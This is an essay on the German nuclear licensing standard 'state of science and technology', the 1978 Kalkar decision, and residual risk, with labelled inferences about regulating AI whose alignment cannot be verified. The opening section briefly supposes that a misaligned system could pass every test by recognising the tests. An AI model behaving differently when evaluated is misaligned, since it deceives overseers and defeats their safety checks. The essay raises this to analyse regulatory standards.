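# The "state of science and technology" standard in German nuclear law, residual risk, and AI whose alignment cannot be verified

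## The question, and German technical safety law before 1978

The "state of science and technology" (Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik) is the standard German authorities apply when deciding whether to license a nuclear power plant. The applicant must take the precautions that are necessary according to current scientific knowledge, whether or not other operators take them. Other technical safety laws often require only what competent practitioners accept or can already do. The question is whether this difference matters for artificial intelligence, where developers may be unable to verify that a highly capable system is aligned, meaning that it will behave as they intend. The law could require them to do what good developers do, or to do what is necessary according to current science.

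An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is observing it. Verifying alignment means showing this with adequate confidence, using evidence that an outsider can check. A system may be aligned although no one can prove it, and a misaligned system may pass every test because it recognises the tests. A law may measure a developer's duties by good practice or by scientific necessity. The wording suggests that a developer who has run the tests that careful developers run would meet the first standard, but may fall short of the second if scientists hold that those tests prove too little. The German courts worked out what the stricter wording means in disputes about reactors. Applying their reasoning to AI is an inference that no court is known to have drawn, and there seems to be no published comparison.

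### Open terms, danger and precaution

German statutes on technology often set safety requirements without giving figures. An industrial plant must not cause harmful effects on the environment. The Federal Railway had to run its operations safely, and a high-pressure gas pipeline has to withstand the expected loads and stay tight. Train crashes and pipe ruptures still happen, occasionally even when nobody was careless and the operator had done everything the latest knowledge called for. The jurist Peter Marburger, who collected such clauses in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* ("Technical risk as a legal problem"), remarked that an unsuspecting reader would conclude from them that these accidents cannot happen. He gave two reasons why complete safety is out of reach. Human knowledge of nature is always limited, and at some point more safety costs more than the remaining risk justifies.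 He thought lawyers tended not to mention the second reason.

Legislators choose open terms because fixed values become outdated. Had parliament written a wall thickness for reactor vessels into a statute of 1959, the same figure would have bound everyone in 1977, whatever metallurgists had learned in between. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court defended open wording on this ground, reasoning that rigid rules, if they could be drafted at all, would hold back both technical development and the protection of citizens, whereas an open phrase adapts as knowledge advances. The Court accepted that open wording leaves the hard part of the work to the licensing authorities and, once somebody sues, to the judges, who have to make up for what it called a "regulatory deficit", and that operators and neighbours have to live with some uncertainty about what the law demands.

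The oldest of the open terms is danger (Gefahr). It comes from police law, which allows German authorities to step in to protect public safety and order, and its definition goes back to the Prussian Higher Administrative Court. As Marburger restates it, a danger exists where a state of affairs would probably lead to harm if events took their course unhindered. Harm means a loss to something that the law protects and that somebody actually has, such as life, health or property. The harm need not be certain, only sufficiently probable. In ordinary police work, an officer judges that probability from everyday experience and doesn't need an expert report to recognize, for example, that a loose roof tile above a pavement is a danger.

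This definition is hard to apply to technology for two reasons. Everyday experience does not show how often a weld in a cooling circuit fails, so the forecast has to rest on expert judgement. Technical installations also differ so much in the damage they can do that no single probability threshold suits them all. German courts and scholars therefore hold that the graver the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to establish a danger. Marburger adds that in exceptional cases even a remote possibility is enough. The Federal Constitutional Court applied the same idea to reactors, holding that the accident probability an authority may accept must fall as the possible consequences grow worse.

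Engineers commonly express a technical risk as the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. To illustrate the rule with an invented number, suppose that an authority must act once this product reaches 0.01 expected deaths a year. It must then act when the annual probability of an accident reaches 0.01 divided by the number of deaths the accident would cause.

| Installation (invented) | Deaths in an accident | Yearly probability at which the authority must act |
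|---|---|---|
| Workshop boiler | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| Chemical tank | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reactor | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Suppose experts estimate the chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000 a year for each of the three. That is a thousand times below the line for the boiler and ten times below the line for the tank, but ten times above the line for the reactor. The authority must therefore step in at the reactor, although an accident is no more likely there than at the boiler. In real cases the rule provides no exact formula, only the principle that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the authority must act. The kind of harm matters as well as the amount, so lives weigh more than property.

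The arithmetic also shows two weaknesses in the rule. First, if the possible harm is the death of eight billion people, the threshold falls to about 1 in 800 billion a year, which no test could support. Taken alone, the rule would then forbid every activity that could conceivably lead to such a catastrophe. German law limits the rule through the idea of residual risk (Restrisiko), the uncertainty that everyone must tolerate. Second, the calculation requires a known probability. If some experts put the reactor accident at 1 in 10 million a year and others at 1 in 10,000, their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 1 in a million, and the authority can neither affirm a danger nor rule one out.

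Precaution (Vorsorge) addresses the second weakness. It covers measures against harm, including harm that people only suspect because their knowledge is incomplete. In the nuclear literature, it came to stand between the other two terms. Lawrence (1989), in *Grundrechtsschutz, technischer Wandel und Generationenverantwortung*, a dissertation on the constitutional basis of residual risk, divides all conceivable nuclear risks among averting danger, taking precautions against risk, and residual risk.

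According to one view in that literature, the state must avert a danger whatever the cost, and may weigh cost against benefit only for precautions below the threshold of danger. Where that threshold lies therefore affects a good deal of spending. Marburger agreed that cost is irrelevant where a danger is plain, but he denied that the boundary is ever that clear, since risk and danger differ only in degree. He also wanted to count the risk of doing without a technology, because an industrial country also endangers lives if it makes its power stations too expensive to keep.

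Marburger nevertheless argued that the state's constitutional duty to protect life forbids it to admit a novel technology as long as people cannot sufficiently control its risks. Read literally, this principle would count against a developer whose AI system nobody can show to be aligned. But Marburger was thinking of physical hazards. He expressly excluded electronic data processing, which he treated as a matter of privacy, and microelectronics, which he treated as a matter of jobs. The principle also depends on another open term, "sufficiently".

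### What an applicant must show under section 7

The Atomic Energy Act of 23 December 1959 gave reactors their legal basis in West Germany, at a time when the political parties agreed on the peaceful use of nuclear power. Companies built 32 commercial reactors under it between 1962 and 1989, according to *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter 2013). The Act aimed both to promote nuclear energy and to protect people against its hazards, and lawyers came to agree that protection takes priority.

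Under section 7(1), anyone who builds or operates an installation for producing or splitting nuclear fuel needs a licence. Section 7(2) lists the conditions, including that the people responsible are reliable and have the necessary knowledge. The relevant condition here is no. 3, which in translation allows the authority to grant the licence only if the applicant has taken the precaution that is necessary, according to the state of science and technology, against harm from the construction and operation of the installation.

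The German text of no. 3 requires "erforderliche Vorsorge gegen Schäden", necessary precaution against harm. The authority must judge what is necessary by the state of science and technology, and may not issue the licence if it finds a necessary precaution missing. The provision sets no accident probability and lists no components. It also does not refer to what other operators do, so an applicant cannot satisfy it merely by proving that every reactor in the country has the same vessel and pumps. The drafters wrote "precaution" rather than "danger", and courts and scholars disagreed for years about how far precaution extends beyond averting dangers.

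Applicants make part of their case in public. A new federal ordinance on the licensing procedure came into force on 1 March 1977, during the disputes described below. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin*, it specified which documents applicants had to submit and gave the public more time to inspect them, including papers that explained the project to people without technical training. Objectors could then argue their case at a hearing. If more than 300 people objected, the authority could serve its summonses and decisions by public notice. A separate part of the ordinance covered partial licences. German authorities licensed reactors in steps, and a first partial licence allowed building work to begin long before anyone decided on operation. Neighbours who wanted to stop a plant therefore usually sued over a reactor that did not yet exist, and judges had to assess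 its safety from drawings and calculations.

### The burst-protection rulings of 1977

One such plant was to stand at Wyhl, a village of about 3,000 people on the Upper Rhine. *Environmentalists Protest the Construction of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl* (1975), from German History in Documents and Images, describes plans for four units of 1,300 megawatts each, which would have made the plant the largest nuclear power station in the world. A public discussion took place in the village in July 1973. In 1975 opponents, including local farmers, occupied the building site for nine months. Other opponents went to court.

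Their case in the Freiburg administrative court mainly concerned the reactor pressure vessel, the steel container enclosing the core. A plant's emergency cooling can compensate for a broken pipe, but only if the vessel stays intact. Engineers considered a burst extremely unlikely, but according to Winter, the court ruled in 1977 that the vessel still needed a concrete mantle as additional protection in case it burst. The judgment did not last, because two higher courts later found that it exaggerated the safety requirements.

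Opponents of nuclear power welcomed the ruling. *Wehrt euch, leistet Widerstand* ("Defend yourselves, resist"), an essay from the civil-rights association Humanistische Union, took it to mean that nobody may take a calculated risk with bystanders' lives, and argues that such risks must be excluded because calculated dangers become real sooner or later. Lawrence classifies the ruling as a demand for "absolute safety", which amounts to an objection because absolute safety does not exist in nuclear technology. That label is not quite fair to the court. A concrete mantle limits the damage from one particular failure, even if the engineers' estimate of that failure is wrong, but it does not make a reactor absolutely safe.

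Critics of such demands argued that the concept of danger in police law had always required a real probability of harm. In their view, a purely theoretical chain of events does not reach that level if it has never occurred and nobody can describe it in technical detail once the prescribed safety measures are in place. The administrative court in Würzburg reportedly agreed with them about burst protection in the same year and did not require it.

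Both results came from the same sentence in the Act, section 7(2) no. 3, which left unclear which reading of "necessary" was correct. The inverse rule could not settle the matter either, because nobody doubted that a burst vessel would be a catastrophe. The dispute was about how far to trust a very low probability that had to be calculated because no vessel of this kind had ever burst. A judge who allows the plant to go ahead without a mantle relies on that estimate, while one who orders the mantle wants protection in case the estimate is wrong.

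### The farmer's suit against the Kalkar reactor

The sentence came before the Constitutional Court in a case about a different kind of reactor, the SNR-300 at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia near the Dutch border. It was a fast breeder, a reactor that turns uranium into plutonium as it runs and can produce more fuel than it uses. Its coolant was to be liquid sodium, which can explode on contact with water. The technology was attractive because West Germany had little uranium of its own, but it would have meant handling plutonium, the material of atomic bombs, on an industrial scale. The reactor never went into operation, but in the 1970s the federal government regarded it as the prototype that would help it decide later whether to build breeders commercially.

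On 18 December 1972 the authorities granted the first partial construction permit. Josef Maas, who owned a farm within a mile of the site, sued to have it revoked. The administrative court rejected his argument that the permit infringed his rights to life and personality, and dismissed the suit. He appealed to the higher administrative court for North Rhine-Westphalia in Münster.

The Münster court feared that the industrial use of breeder reactors could lead to dangerous constraints, with consequences for individual freedom. Fears of this kind were common at the time, and the catchword for them was the "atomic state", a country that has to watch its citizens closely because it has plutonium to guard. The court thought that such an important decision belonged to parliament, which should have set more concrete criteria for breeders in the Act and declared there that it was ready to accept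 the risks.

A German court that considers a statute unconstitutional must stay the case and refer the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, as the Münster judges did on 18 August 1977. According to an abstract of their decision, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), they held that section 7, insofar as it allowed the licensing of fast breeders, violated the separation of powers, the principle of parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. They found all three principles in Article 20 of the Basic Law, the German constitution.

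The contents of a Chinese translation of the later judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court's *【快滋生反應器核電廠案】判決* (1978), list the parties' replies. The federal government objected that the Münster judges had stretched the doctrine that parliament itself must decide essential matters, and had misjudged the possible consequences of breeder technology. It argued that the existing Act already showed that parliament was in charge. A party that had joined the proceedings pointed out that Kalkar was only an experimental plant. Maas went further than the court that had referred his case. He warned of the effects of a plutonium economy and argued that section 7(2) no. 3 itself was incompatible with the right to life and physical integrity in Article 2(2) of the Basic Law.

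The Constitutional Court had to decide whether parliament may leave the required level of safety to a phrase as open as the "state of science and technology", and it could hardly do that without explaining what the phrase demands. Strictly speaking, it did not have to decide whether the reactor at Kalkar was safe.

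## 1978: the three tiers of technical standards in the Kalkar decision

In the Kalkar decision of 8 August 1978, the Second Senate of the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously held that section 7(1) and (2) of the Atomic Energy Act were compatible with the Basic Law, even where they allowed the authorities to license fast breeders. The Court agreed with the Münster court that the choice for or against nuclear energy affects citizens so deeply that only parliament may make it. But it found that parliament had made that choice in 1959 and had included breeders, since the official reasons for the bill already mentioned reactors that produce plutonium. The Court also held that parliament did not have to declare that it accepted the risks, just as road traffic law is not unconstitutional merely because it lacks a statement that parliament accepts the risks of driving.

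The Court still had to decide whether the phrase "state of science and technology" in section 7(2) no. 3 was precise enough. It compared the phrase with two others that German statutes use to tie legal duties to technical knowledge. The three phrases differ in whom an official has to consult, what counts as proof, and how old the knowledge is by the time it becomes binding.

### What the authority has to find out

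The lowest tier consists of the "generally recognised rules of technology" (allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik). The Court's example was section 3(1) of the Machine Protection Act of 1968, under which officials decided whether a machine or tool could go on the market. An official applying this standard only has to establish which opinion prevails among the people who work with such machines, not whether that opinion is right. Marburger describes the rules as methods that practitioners have tried and that have proved themselves in use. A new guard for a circular saw therefore cannot qualify in its first year, however good it is, because hardly anyone has worked with it. The standard is convenient for judges, who can hear a few practitioners and decide. Its weakness, according to the Court, is that the law always lags behind advancing technology.

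The "state of the art" (Stand der Technik) avoids much of this delay. The Court found this standard in section 5 no. 2 of the Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, which deals with air pollution and other harmful effects of industrial plants. General recognition and a long record of use are not decisive, so the duty moves to the front of technical development. Marburger's definition, taken from the same Act, covers safety solutions that engineers have reached with the latest knowledge and that control hazards especially well. Experiments must have shown that these solutions will work in practice, but other plants need not have adopted them yet, so a filter that runs successfully in one factory can become the standard for factories that lack it.

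This makes the work of officials and judges harder. When engineers disagree about the filter, counting opinions does not help, because the majority may be out of date. The Court said that authorities and courts have to enter the engineers' dispute themselves and work out what is technically necessary, suitable and appropriate.

Under the "state of science and technology", the official has to find out which precautions are necessary according to the latest scientific knowledge. Marburger, quoting the jurist Breuer, places this duty "at the front of scientific progress". The official must look beyond engineering to the results of other disciplines, and an outsider's result counts in principle as much as the prevailing view. For Marburger, though, a hypothesis counts only if researchers have tested it by experiment and it has withstood refutation well enough. The delay is shortest under this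 standard, since a research result can bind an applicant before any manufacturer has turned it into equipment.

The Court admitted that authorities have more difficulty determining what is known under the "state of science and technology" standard than under the state of the art. If expert reports contradict each other, an authority must take a position on a scientific controversy. The Court left open how closely judges may review that position, and the administrative courts worked this out in later cases.

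### When nobody can yet build the necessary precaution

The three phrases differ by degree, each closer to current research than the one before, but the Court added a rule that makes the highest tier different in kind. Translated from a complete Chinese version of the decision, the rule reads roughly: "If technology cannot yet achieve this, no licence should issue." The Court concluded that what is technically feasible at present does not limit the necessary precaution. Donald Kommers omitted both statements from his abridged English translation. In his version, the Court says only that section 7(2) no. 3 "goes a step further" than the state of the art and that it calls for stronger efforts to keep regulations up to date.

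The missing rule matters because the state of the art consists of methods that exist. An authority can order a factory to install the best existing filter, but not one that nobody has invented, so an operator who has installed the best filter has met this standard. Under section 7(2) no. 3, the authority first considers the possible harm, then establishes what would be necessary to prevent it, and only then looks at what the applicant has. If the necessary device does not exist, the applicant cannot meet the requirement, and it is no defence that nobody could do better.

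The rule was older than the Kalkar decision. The Federal Constitutional Court cited a 1972 judgment of the Federal Administrative Court for it, and also referred to a 1977 judgment of the Freiburg administrative court, which had ordered the concrete mantle for the reactor vessel at Wyhl. The Federal Administrative Court also took up the idea in its statement to the Constitutional Court on Kalkar. Its judges conceded that they did not yet know enough about breeders to assess them. They wrote that if experts confirmed the dangers feared in Münster and nobody could prevent them, section 7(2) no. 3 could be read as requiring a precaution that is at present unattainable. The authority would then have to refuse the licence, but the statute would remain constitutional. This reading answers the Münster court's fear that parliament had given the executive a free hand with breeders, because the Act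 itself would stop a technology that turned out to be uncontrollable.

If the Court's rule applied to AI, a developer could not excuse a missing proof of alignment by arguing that no method of proof exists, provided that scientists considered such a proof necessary. This is an inference, not case law. The rule prevents applicants from avoiding a necessary precaution because it is not feasible, but it does not determine which precautions are necessary. The Court dealt separately with uncertainty so slight that everyone has to live with it.

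Some lawyers wanted to soften the rule. Marburger pointed out that engineers can improve almost any safety standard if cost is ignored, so a duty limited only by human knowledge would be practically unlimited. He doubted that the Court could have meant this and wanted to read the constitutional principle of proportionality into section 7, so that cost would count there too. His argument covers measures that are available but expensive, not measures that science requires but no one can supply. Nolte's revised dissertation on section 7(2) no. 3, *Rechtliche Anforderungen an die technische Sicherheit von Kernanlagen* (1984), comes closer to that second case. Its criteria for precaution against mere risk, as distinct from averting danger, include a limit to what is technically feasible, which a heading describes as "principle and exception". If feasibility does limit precaution in the ordinary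 case, the refusal rule applies much less widely. The Court's wording, however, draws no such distinction and refers to necessary precaution as a whole.

### A weld under the three standards

An invented example shows how the phrases work. The builder of a pressure vessel has to show that its welds contain no dangerous cracks. The technical code prescribes an ultrasonic inspection that finds cracks at least 5 millimetres deep, and nearly all inspectors have used it for twenty years. Three especially well-run plants have a newer scanner, proven in trials, that finds cracks at least 2 millimetres deep. Several laboratories then expose test pieces to the heat and pressure of a running plant and find that a 1-millimetre crack can grow through the wall before the next inspection. No instrument can find a crack that small in a finished vessel.

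| Inspection | Smallest crack it finds | Generally recognised rules of technology | State of the art | State of science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code method | 5 mm | Sufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Newer scanner | 2 mm | Sufficient | Sufficient | Insufficient |
| Not yet invented | 1 mm | Not required | Not required | Necessary, unless another precaution closes the gap |

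The last entry needs its qualification because section 7 requires precaution against harm, not a particular inspection. The builder might forge the vessel in one piece so that it has no weld, run it at a pressure at which small cracks do not grow, or inspect it every month instead of every year. If the laboratory results show that one of these measures is enough, the authority can grant the licence even though nobody has invented the better scanner. If none is enough, the authority has to refuse, and the good record of the three well-run plants does not help the builder, because all three used a scanner that could not have found the cracks.

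The case is harder if only one laboratory has reported the growing cracks and nobody has repeated its experiment. Marburger's limit would probably allow the authority to disregard the report. He reasoned that a standard open to untested theories would admit more error, and so perhaps more risk, than the two lower standards. This is convincing if the untested theory is that the weld will hold, but much less so if the theory is that the weld may fail, because an authority that heeds a false warning wastes money but seldom endangers anybody. Precaution also covers suspected harm, for which the evidence is by definition incomplete.

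The state-of-the-art column also simplifies the statute. Section 5 no. 2 of the Federal Immission Control Act uses the state of the art to measure precaution, while no. 1 separately forbids operators to cause harmful effects and other dangers. If the laboratory results established a danger, an authority could apparently refuse to license a chemical plant with the same weld under no. 1, without considering what the best plants do. A practice-based tier therefore leaves a gap mainly where the harm is only suspected or is too improbable to count as a danger.

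### Why the Court found the open wording precise enough

The farmer Josef Maas had argued before the Federal Constitutional Court that section 7(2) no. 3 was too vague to protect anyone, because the Act did not specify whether the necessary precaution depended on the probability of an accident or on its consequences. He also pointed to the administrative courts' contradictory rulings. He concluded that Parliament had let officials decide how far the state protects the life and health of the population.

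The government of North Rhine-Westphalia, whose ministers had issued the permit, answered that an authority that consults experts when it makes its decision sets more exact and more current requirements than parliament could have written in 1959. It also found the Münster court's position odd because it implied that the same words were clear enough for an ordinary reactor but too vague for a breeder.

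The Court agreed that the words were open but held that this did not make them unconstitutional. How precise a law must be depends on its subject and on how deeply it affects people, and it can be less precise where circumstances vary widely or change quickly. Reactor safety depends on calculation methods, the strength of materials, how equipment responds to faults and how people behave. These factors influence one another, and research keeps changing what people know about each. Parliament could set fixed values for fairly stable quantities, such as limits on certain kinds of radiation exposure. If it tried to fix everything, it would have to pass impractical rules or give up regulating, and either would harm the rights that the law should protect.

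The judges also saw this openness as an advantage for citizens. They called it "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" (dynamischer Grundrechtsschutz), above all the rights to life and physical integrity. In the weld example, the authority would have to apply the laboratories' results to the next applicant even though the Act had not changed. The Court considered the executive better equipped than parliament to make these constant adjustments.

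Ernst Benda, then president of the Constitutional Court, extended this idea beyond new applicants. In a lecture printed in Benda, Joschek and colleagues (1981), *Technische Risiken und Recht*, he said that the state has a duty to improve safety measures that no longer match current knowledge. He added that in an extreme case citizens might be able to bring a constitutional complaint against a legislature that does nothing, a possibility the Court had recently considered in a dispute about aircraft noise at Düsseldorf. The Kalkar decision contains a related duty for parliament, which may have to reconsider an earlier decision if developments that nobody could foresee undermine its basis.

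Under most German licensing laws, an applicant who meets the conditions has a right to the licence. Under Section 7(2) of the Act, the authority may refuse even if every listed condition is met. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, had asked for this discretion in 1958 because nuclear law was a new field. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted it for special, unforeseen circumstances, given how dangerous the installations could be and how little experience anyone had with them.

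The judges expected uncertainty about what the Act demands to shrink as ordinances, administrative practice and judgments accumulated. A few years later, Nolte still found considerable uncertainty. Before the Atomic Energy Act, the phrase "state of science and technology" had appeared only in one paragraph of the Trade Code, where nobody had examined its meaning. By the early 1980s, opponents had gone to court over all ten nuclear plants that had been under construction in 1979. Nolte also saw a cause that time would not remove. Scientific knowledge keeps changing, so even if a court settles what the words of the Act mean, the state of science has to be established afresh for each case.

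Marburger reports that critics thought officials and judges were overburdened and investors in large projects lacked the legal certainty they need. The jurist Lukes proposed that expert committees write technical requirements with the force of law, perhaps as specialised parliaments below the real one, which would have required a constitutional amendment. Marburger took the complaint seriously and thought that a large number of open terms can look like an attempt to avoid political responsibility. Binding, detailed rules would give investors more certainty, but they would also bring back the delay the Court wanted to avoid, unless the committees revised them as fast as research advanced.

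### Whether the tiers can be told apart

The three phrases arguably overlap in practice. Marburger defines the upper two in similar terms. He includes the newest knowledge in the state of the art if experiments show that a solution works, and he excludes anything researchers have not tested from the state of science and technology. Under either phrase, an official looks for recent results with experimental support and will often ask the same people for them. Lawmakers have added to the confusion by introducing further variants. The Chemicals Act of 1980 refers in one place to the "state of scientific knowledge", and Marburger cited the Act as a warning against multiplying such terms.

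The phrases also contain no numbers. Marburger gives the example of a structural engineer checking a concrete ceiling. Knowing that the ceiling must comply with the recognised rules is of little use to him, because he needs its thickness, the concrete mix and the arrangement of the steel. He finds such figures in the technical standards of private associations. For reactors, a public committee of experts, the Kerntechnischer Ausschuss, issues technical rules. These rules usually do not bind citizens or courts, but an official without expertise of his own will turn to them. If he treats compliance with them as sufficient, he applies the highest tier much as he would apply the lowest.

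The word "science" is open to a similar reading. Nolte discusses two ways to set the limit of acceptable risk under section 7: it follows from the prevailing views of the experts concerned, or the person applying the law sets it, using the state of science and technology as the measure. On the first reading, the authority asks what most reactor specialists consider necessary. This is close to asking practitioners for the prevailing opinion, although these specialists work in research institutes. They may also share the assumptions of the industry they advise. After spending their careers on reactors, they could be slow to call a precaution necessary when they know that nobody can build it. Authorities would then never have occasion to apply the refusal rule, even though it would remain valid law.

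The text of the Kalkar decision supports the other reading. The Court accepted the prevailing opinion among practitioners as sufficient only where a statute refers to the generally recognised rules. For reactors, it required the executive to draw on all scientifically and technically defensible knowledge and to judge without arbitrariness. An official who simply follows the majority of specialists meets neither requirement. Marburger's remark about outsiders also supports this reading, since a well-tested result is no less relevant when only one group has obtained it.

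The difference between the two upper phrases also remains if the authority has only one set of experts. Suppose it consults the same ten specialists about the weld under both phrases. For the state of the art, it asks them for the best method that works, and they name the scanner that finds cracks of 2 millimetres. For the state of science and technology, it asks whether this scanner is enough to prevent a burst, and they say that it is not. The first answer leads to a licence and the second to a refusal. The results differ in this way when science has recognised a hazard that engineers cannot yet control. Where the specialists consider the best available method sufficient, both phrases lead to the same result, and this may well be so for most parts of a reactor.

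## 1978: residual risk and the threshold of practical reason

The refusal rule bars a reactor that lacks a necessary precaution, but it does not specify when the precautions are enough. No pressure vessel is certain to hold, and experts can always think of one more device that might help. The Federal Constitutional Court reached this problem late in the Kalkar decision, when it asked whether section 7 violates the right to life and physical integrity. Josef Maas had warned that an accident at the reactor could cause more than 40,000 cases of lung cancer from inhaled plutonium alone, and that nobody could rule such an accident out. The Court did not discuss his figures. It accepted that the Act allows a licence even though some possibility of future harm remains, and explained why the constitution permits this.

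### The duty to protect

Basic rights in Germany primarily protect citizens against the state. Maas was worried about a reactor that a company wanted to run, and the Court found that the Act itself did not infringe his rights, since at most a particular licence could do that. But it held that basic rights also express values that bind parliament, the authorities and the judges. From Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, which obliges all state authority to respect and protect human dignity, the Court derived a duty to protect. Parliament must therefore write its laws so that they also limit the danger of future violations, and the state cannot defend a risky statute by saying that no accident has happened yet.

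How much parliament must do depends on the kind of danger, how close and how large it is, how highly the constitution ranks what is at stake, and which rules already exist. The Court considered the possible consequences of nuclear energy so grave that even a remote probability of them triggers the duty. This applies the inverse rule from police law to parliament. A remaining remote probability does not by itself mean that parliament has breached its duty, so the Court still had to determine how much safety would satisfy it.

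### Why the Court rejected absolute certainty

The Court began by observing that anyone estimating future harm relies largely on the past. They count how often something has gone wrong and assume that similar processes will fail about as often. Insurers can do this for boilers because many boilers have burst. For a new type of reactor, there are too few past cases to estimate a frequency, so parliament has to rely on simulations.

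Both methods can mislead, and the Court argued that more data would not fully solve the problem, because even a law of nature rests on human experience, and new experience may correct it. The Court called this "approximate knowledge" (Annäherungswissen). Kersten (2012) translates the passage in *A Farewell to Residual Risk?*, a legal essay on nuclear power, and stresses that what experts believe today may therefore be an error that nobody has yet discovered.

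No statute can therefore guarantee that a licensed plant will never harm anyone. A court that demanded one would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and prevent the state from licensing almost any technology. The Federal Constitutional Court concluded that estimates based on "practical reason" (praktische Vernunft) have to suffice for ordering life in society.

This argument is convincing against a demand for absolute certainty. No lift, chemical tank or reactor can meet that demand, so the demand cannot help anyone decide which of them to allow. But the argument does not establish how much uncertainty the law may accept. Parliament could require far stronger evidence for a breeder than for a lift without banning lifts. The Court had to return to the Atomic Energy Act to find the threshold for reactors.

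### What "practically excluded" means

The Court read section 7(2) no. 3 together with the Act's purpose of protecting life, health and property, and found in them a principle of the best possible defence against dangers and the best possible precaution against risks. The authority may grant a licence only if, according to the state of science and technology, harm to life, health or property appears practically excluded. Uncertainty beyond this threshold of practical reason comes from the limits of human knowledge. The Court considered it inescapable and therefore a burden that all citizens have to bear as "socially adequate" (sozialadäquat), meaning roughly that people accept it as part of living together.

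An accident can be "practically excluded" without being logically impossible. Every pump, emergency generator and operator in a plant could conceivably fail in the same minute for unrelated reasons, but an authority need not prove that this can never happen if it has good scientific grounds for disregarding the possibility. Still, an applicant who shows only that a burst vessel is unlikely has not yet shown that it is practically excluded. The grounds for excluding it must come from current science rather than from the operator's confidence or a long run without accidents.

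The Court gave no figure for the threshold. It said only that the probability of harm must be as low as possible, and that the graver the possible harm, the lower the probability must be. An authority cannot simply compare a calculated probability with a limit in the Act. It also has to assess how reliable the calculation is, because a result of 1 in 10 million a year does little to rule out harm if it depends on an untested assumption.

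Lawrence describes residual risks as real but either extremely improbable or unknown. A burst pressure vessel is an example of the first kind, since engineers can describe how it would happen and estimate how often. The second kind consists of failures that nobody has thought of, so applicants can guard against them only by adding general safety margins.

The Court's reasoning about approximate knowledge presupposes some knowledge. It covers an engineer who has tested a steel for years and may still be wrong about it, but it gives much less support to an applicant who has no tested theory of how the steel behaves. If the same reasoning is applied to AI, which is again an inference and not case law, a developer would have to offer well-supported grounds for believing that a system is aligned before describing the remaining doubt as residual risk. A developer without such grounds could not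 rely on the general fallibility of science instead.

### Harm and risk that citizens need not accept

The Federal Constitutional Court distinguished residual risk, meaning harm that could conceivably occur, from residual damage (Restschaden), meaning harm that will occur. In Kommers's translation of the decision, section 7(2) no. 3 does not allow for residual damage, but it permits a licence even if nobody can rule out future damage "with absolute certainty".

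The Court supported this reading with Article 19(1) of the Basic Law, which requires a statute that restricts a basic right to name that right. The Atomic Energy Act names physical integrity in section 12(2), but section 7 names no basic right. The Court concluded that section 7 does not authorise even minimal damage from a plant if that damage would infringe a basic right.

Maas claimed that a large plant for reprocessing spent fuel would cause several hundred additional cancer cases each year it operated. If he was right, those cases would be an expected result of running the plant, not the remote possibility of an accident.

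The distinction becomes less clear when a small risk affects many people. Suppose that a plant's routine emissions give each of 10 million people an additional 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer. Each person's risk is very small, but the plant will probably kill about 100 people. The Kalkar decision does not specify whether the authority should assess the risk to each individual or to the whole population. Assessing the risk to the population fits the ban on residual damage better, because otherwise an operator could turn expected deaths into residual risk by spreading them over enough people.

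Residual risk also differs from a known risk that society accepts because of its benefits. We know that road traffic will kill people next year, and parliament allows it because people want to travel. The Court mentioned road traffic only to show that parliament need not declare its acceptance of a risk. It did not weigh electricity against cancer cases in its reasoning about the threshold. If science gives reason to expect a serious accident, cheap power does not make that accident a residual risk. A reactor that nobody needs can still satisfy no. 3 as long as harm is practically excluded.

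Maas had wanted the law to require this comparison. He argued that, where a country can produce the same good in several ways, parliament must ensure that producers use the safest. They should use a more dangerous method only if nothing else works and people cannot do without the good. He also cited forecasts that electricity demand would be lower than people then assumed, so that the country could manage without breeders. The Court did not adopt this rule and treated the comparison of energy sources as part of the political decision for or against nuclear power.

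The risk left by omitting a precaution that scientists consider necessary is not residual risk either. In the earlier example, the builder whose weld may contain cracks that no instrument can find cannot tell the authority that some uncertainty always remains and that citizens have to tolerate it. The uncertainty concerns a hazard that scientists have recognised and the builder has not controlled. Only the doubts that remain when all necessary precautions are in place count as residual risk.

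The executive has discretion in judging whether a plant reaches the threshold, but it cannot lower the threshold. When the Court discussed whether the Act was precise enough, it wrote that parliament had left it largely to the executive to determine which kinds of risk are tolerable and to what extent. Read alone, this might allow an authority to accept a substantial risk for a good enough reason. But the Court added that the authority must follow the principle of the best possible protection, and its later passage on the duty to protect requires that harm be practically excluded.

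### Parliament's choice and the duty to revisit it

All this applies once parliament has decided to permit reactors. The Court was far more reluctant to review that decision. It reasoned that only the future would show whether breeder technology was useful or harmful, and that parliament and the government bear the political responsibility for deciding under such uncertainty. Judges should not substitute their own assessment, because the law gives them no criteria for making one.

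The Court also saw little use in hearing evidence about the consequences for freedom that the Münster judges feared, because these depended on political developments of every kind and no witness could say what they would be. It added that nothing in the Act authorised the surveillance the Münster judges had in mind.

As a counterpart to the reserve, parliament must revisit its decision when unforeseen developments undermine its basis. The Constitutional Court went further for the dangers the Münster court feared. As long as there is reasonable doubt whether these dangers will occur, all state organs must make every effort to recognise them early and counter them by constitutional means. If there are signs that they are becoming probable, parliament may be obliged to legislate again.

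This duty follows from the argument about approximate knowledge. If today's knowledge may be mistaken, a decision based on it can only be provisional, and citizens have reason to bear the remaining uncertainty only if the state corrects the decision when a mistake becomes apparent. Under section 17 of the Act, the authority can do this for individual plants by attaching conditions to a licence, withdrawing it or revoking it.

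Kersten takes a broader view of parliament's power to revisit its decisions. In his view, parliament may reassess a known hazard in the light of experience, even if no new hazard has been discovered. Courts then examine only whether the reassessment is accurate and rational. Parliament is therefore free to give up a technology that the Constitutional Court has allowed. The Act makes the practical exclusion of harm a condition for a licence, but the Kalkar decision does not oblige parliament to keep offering such licences.

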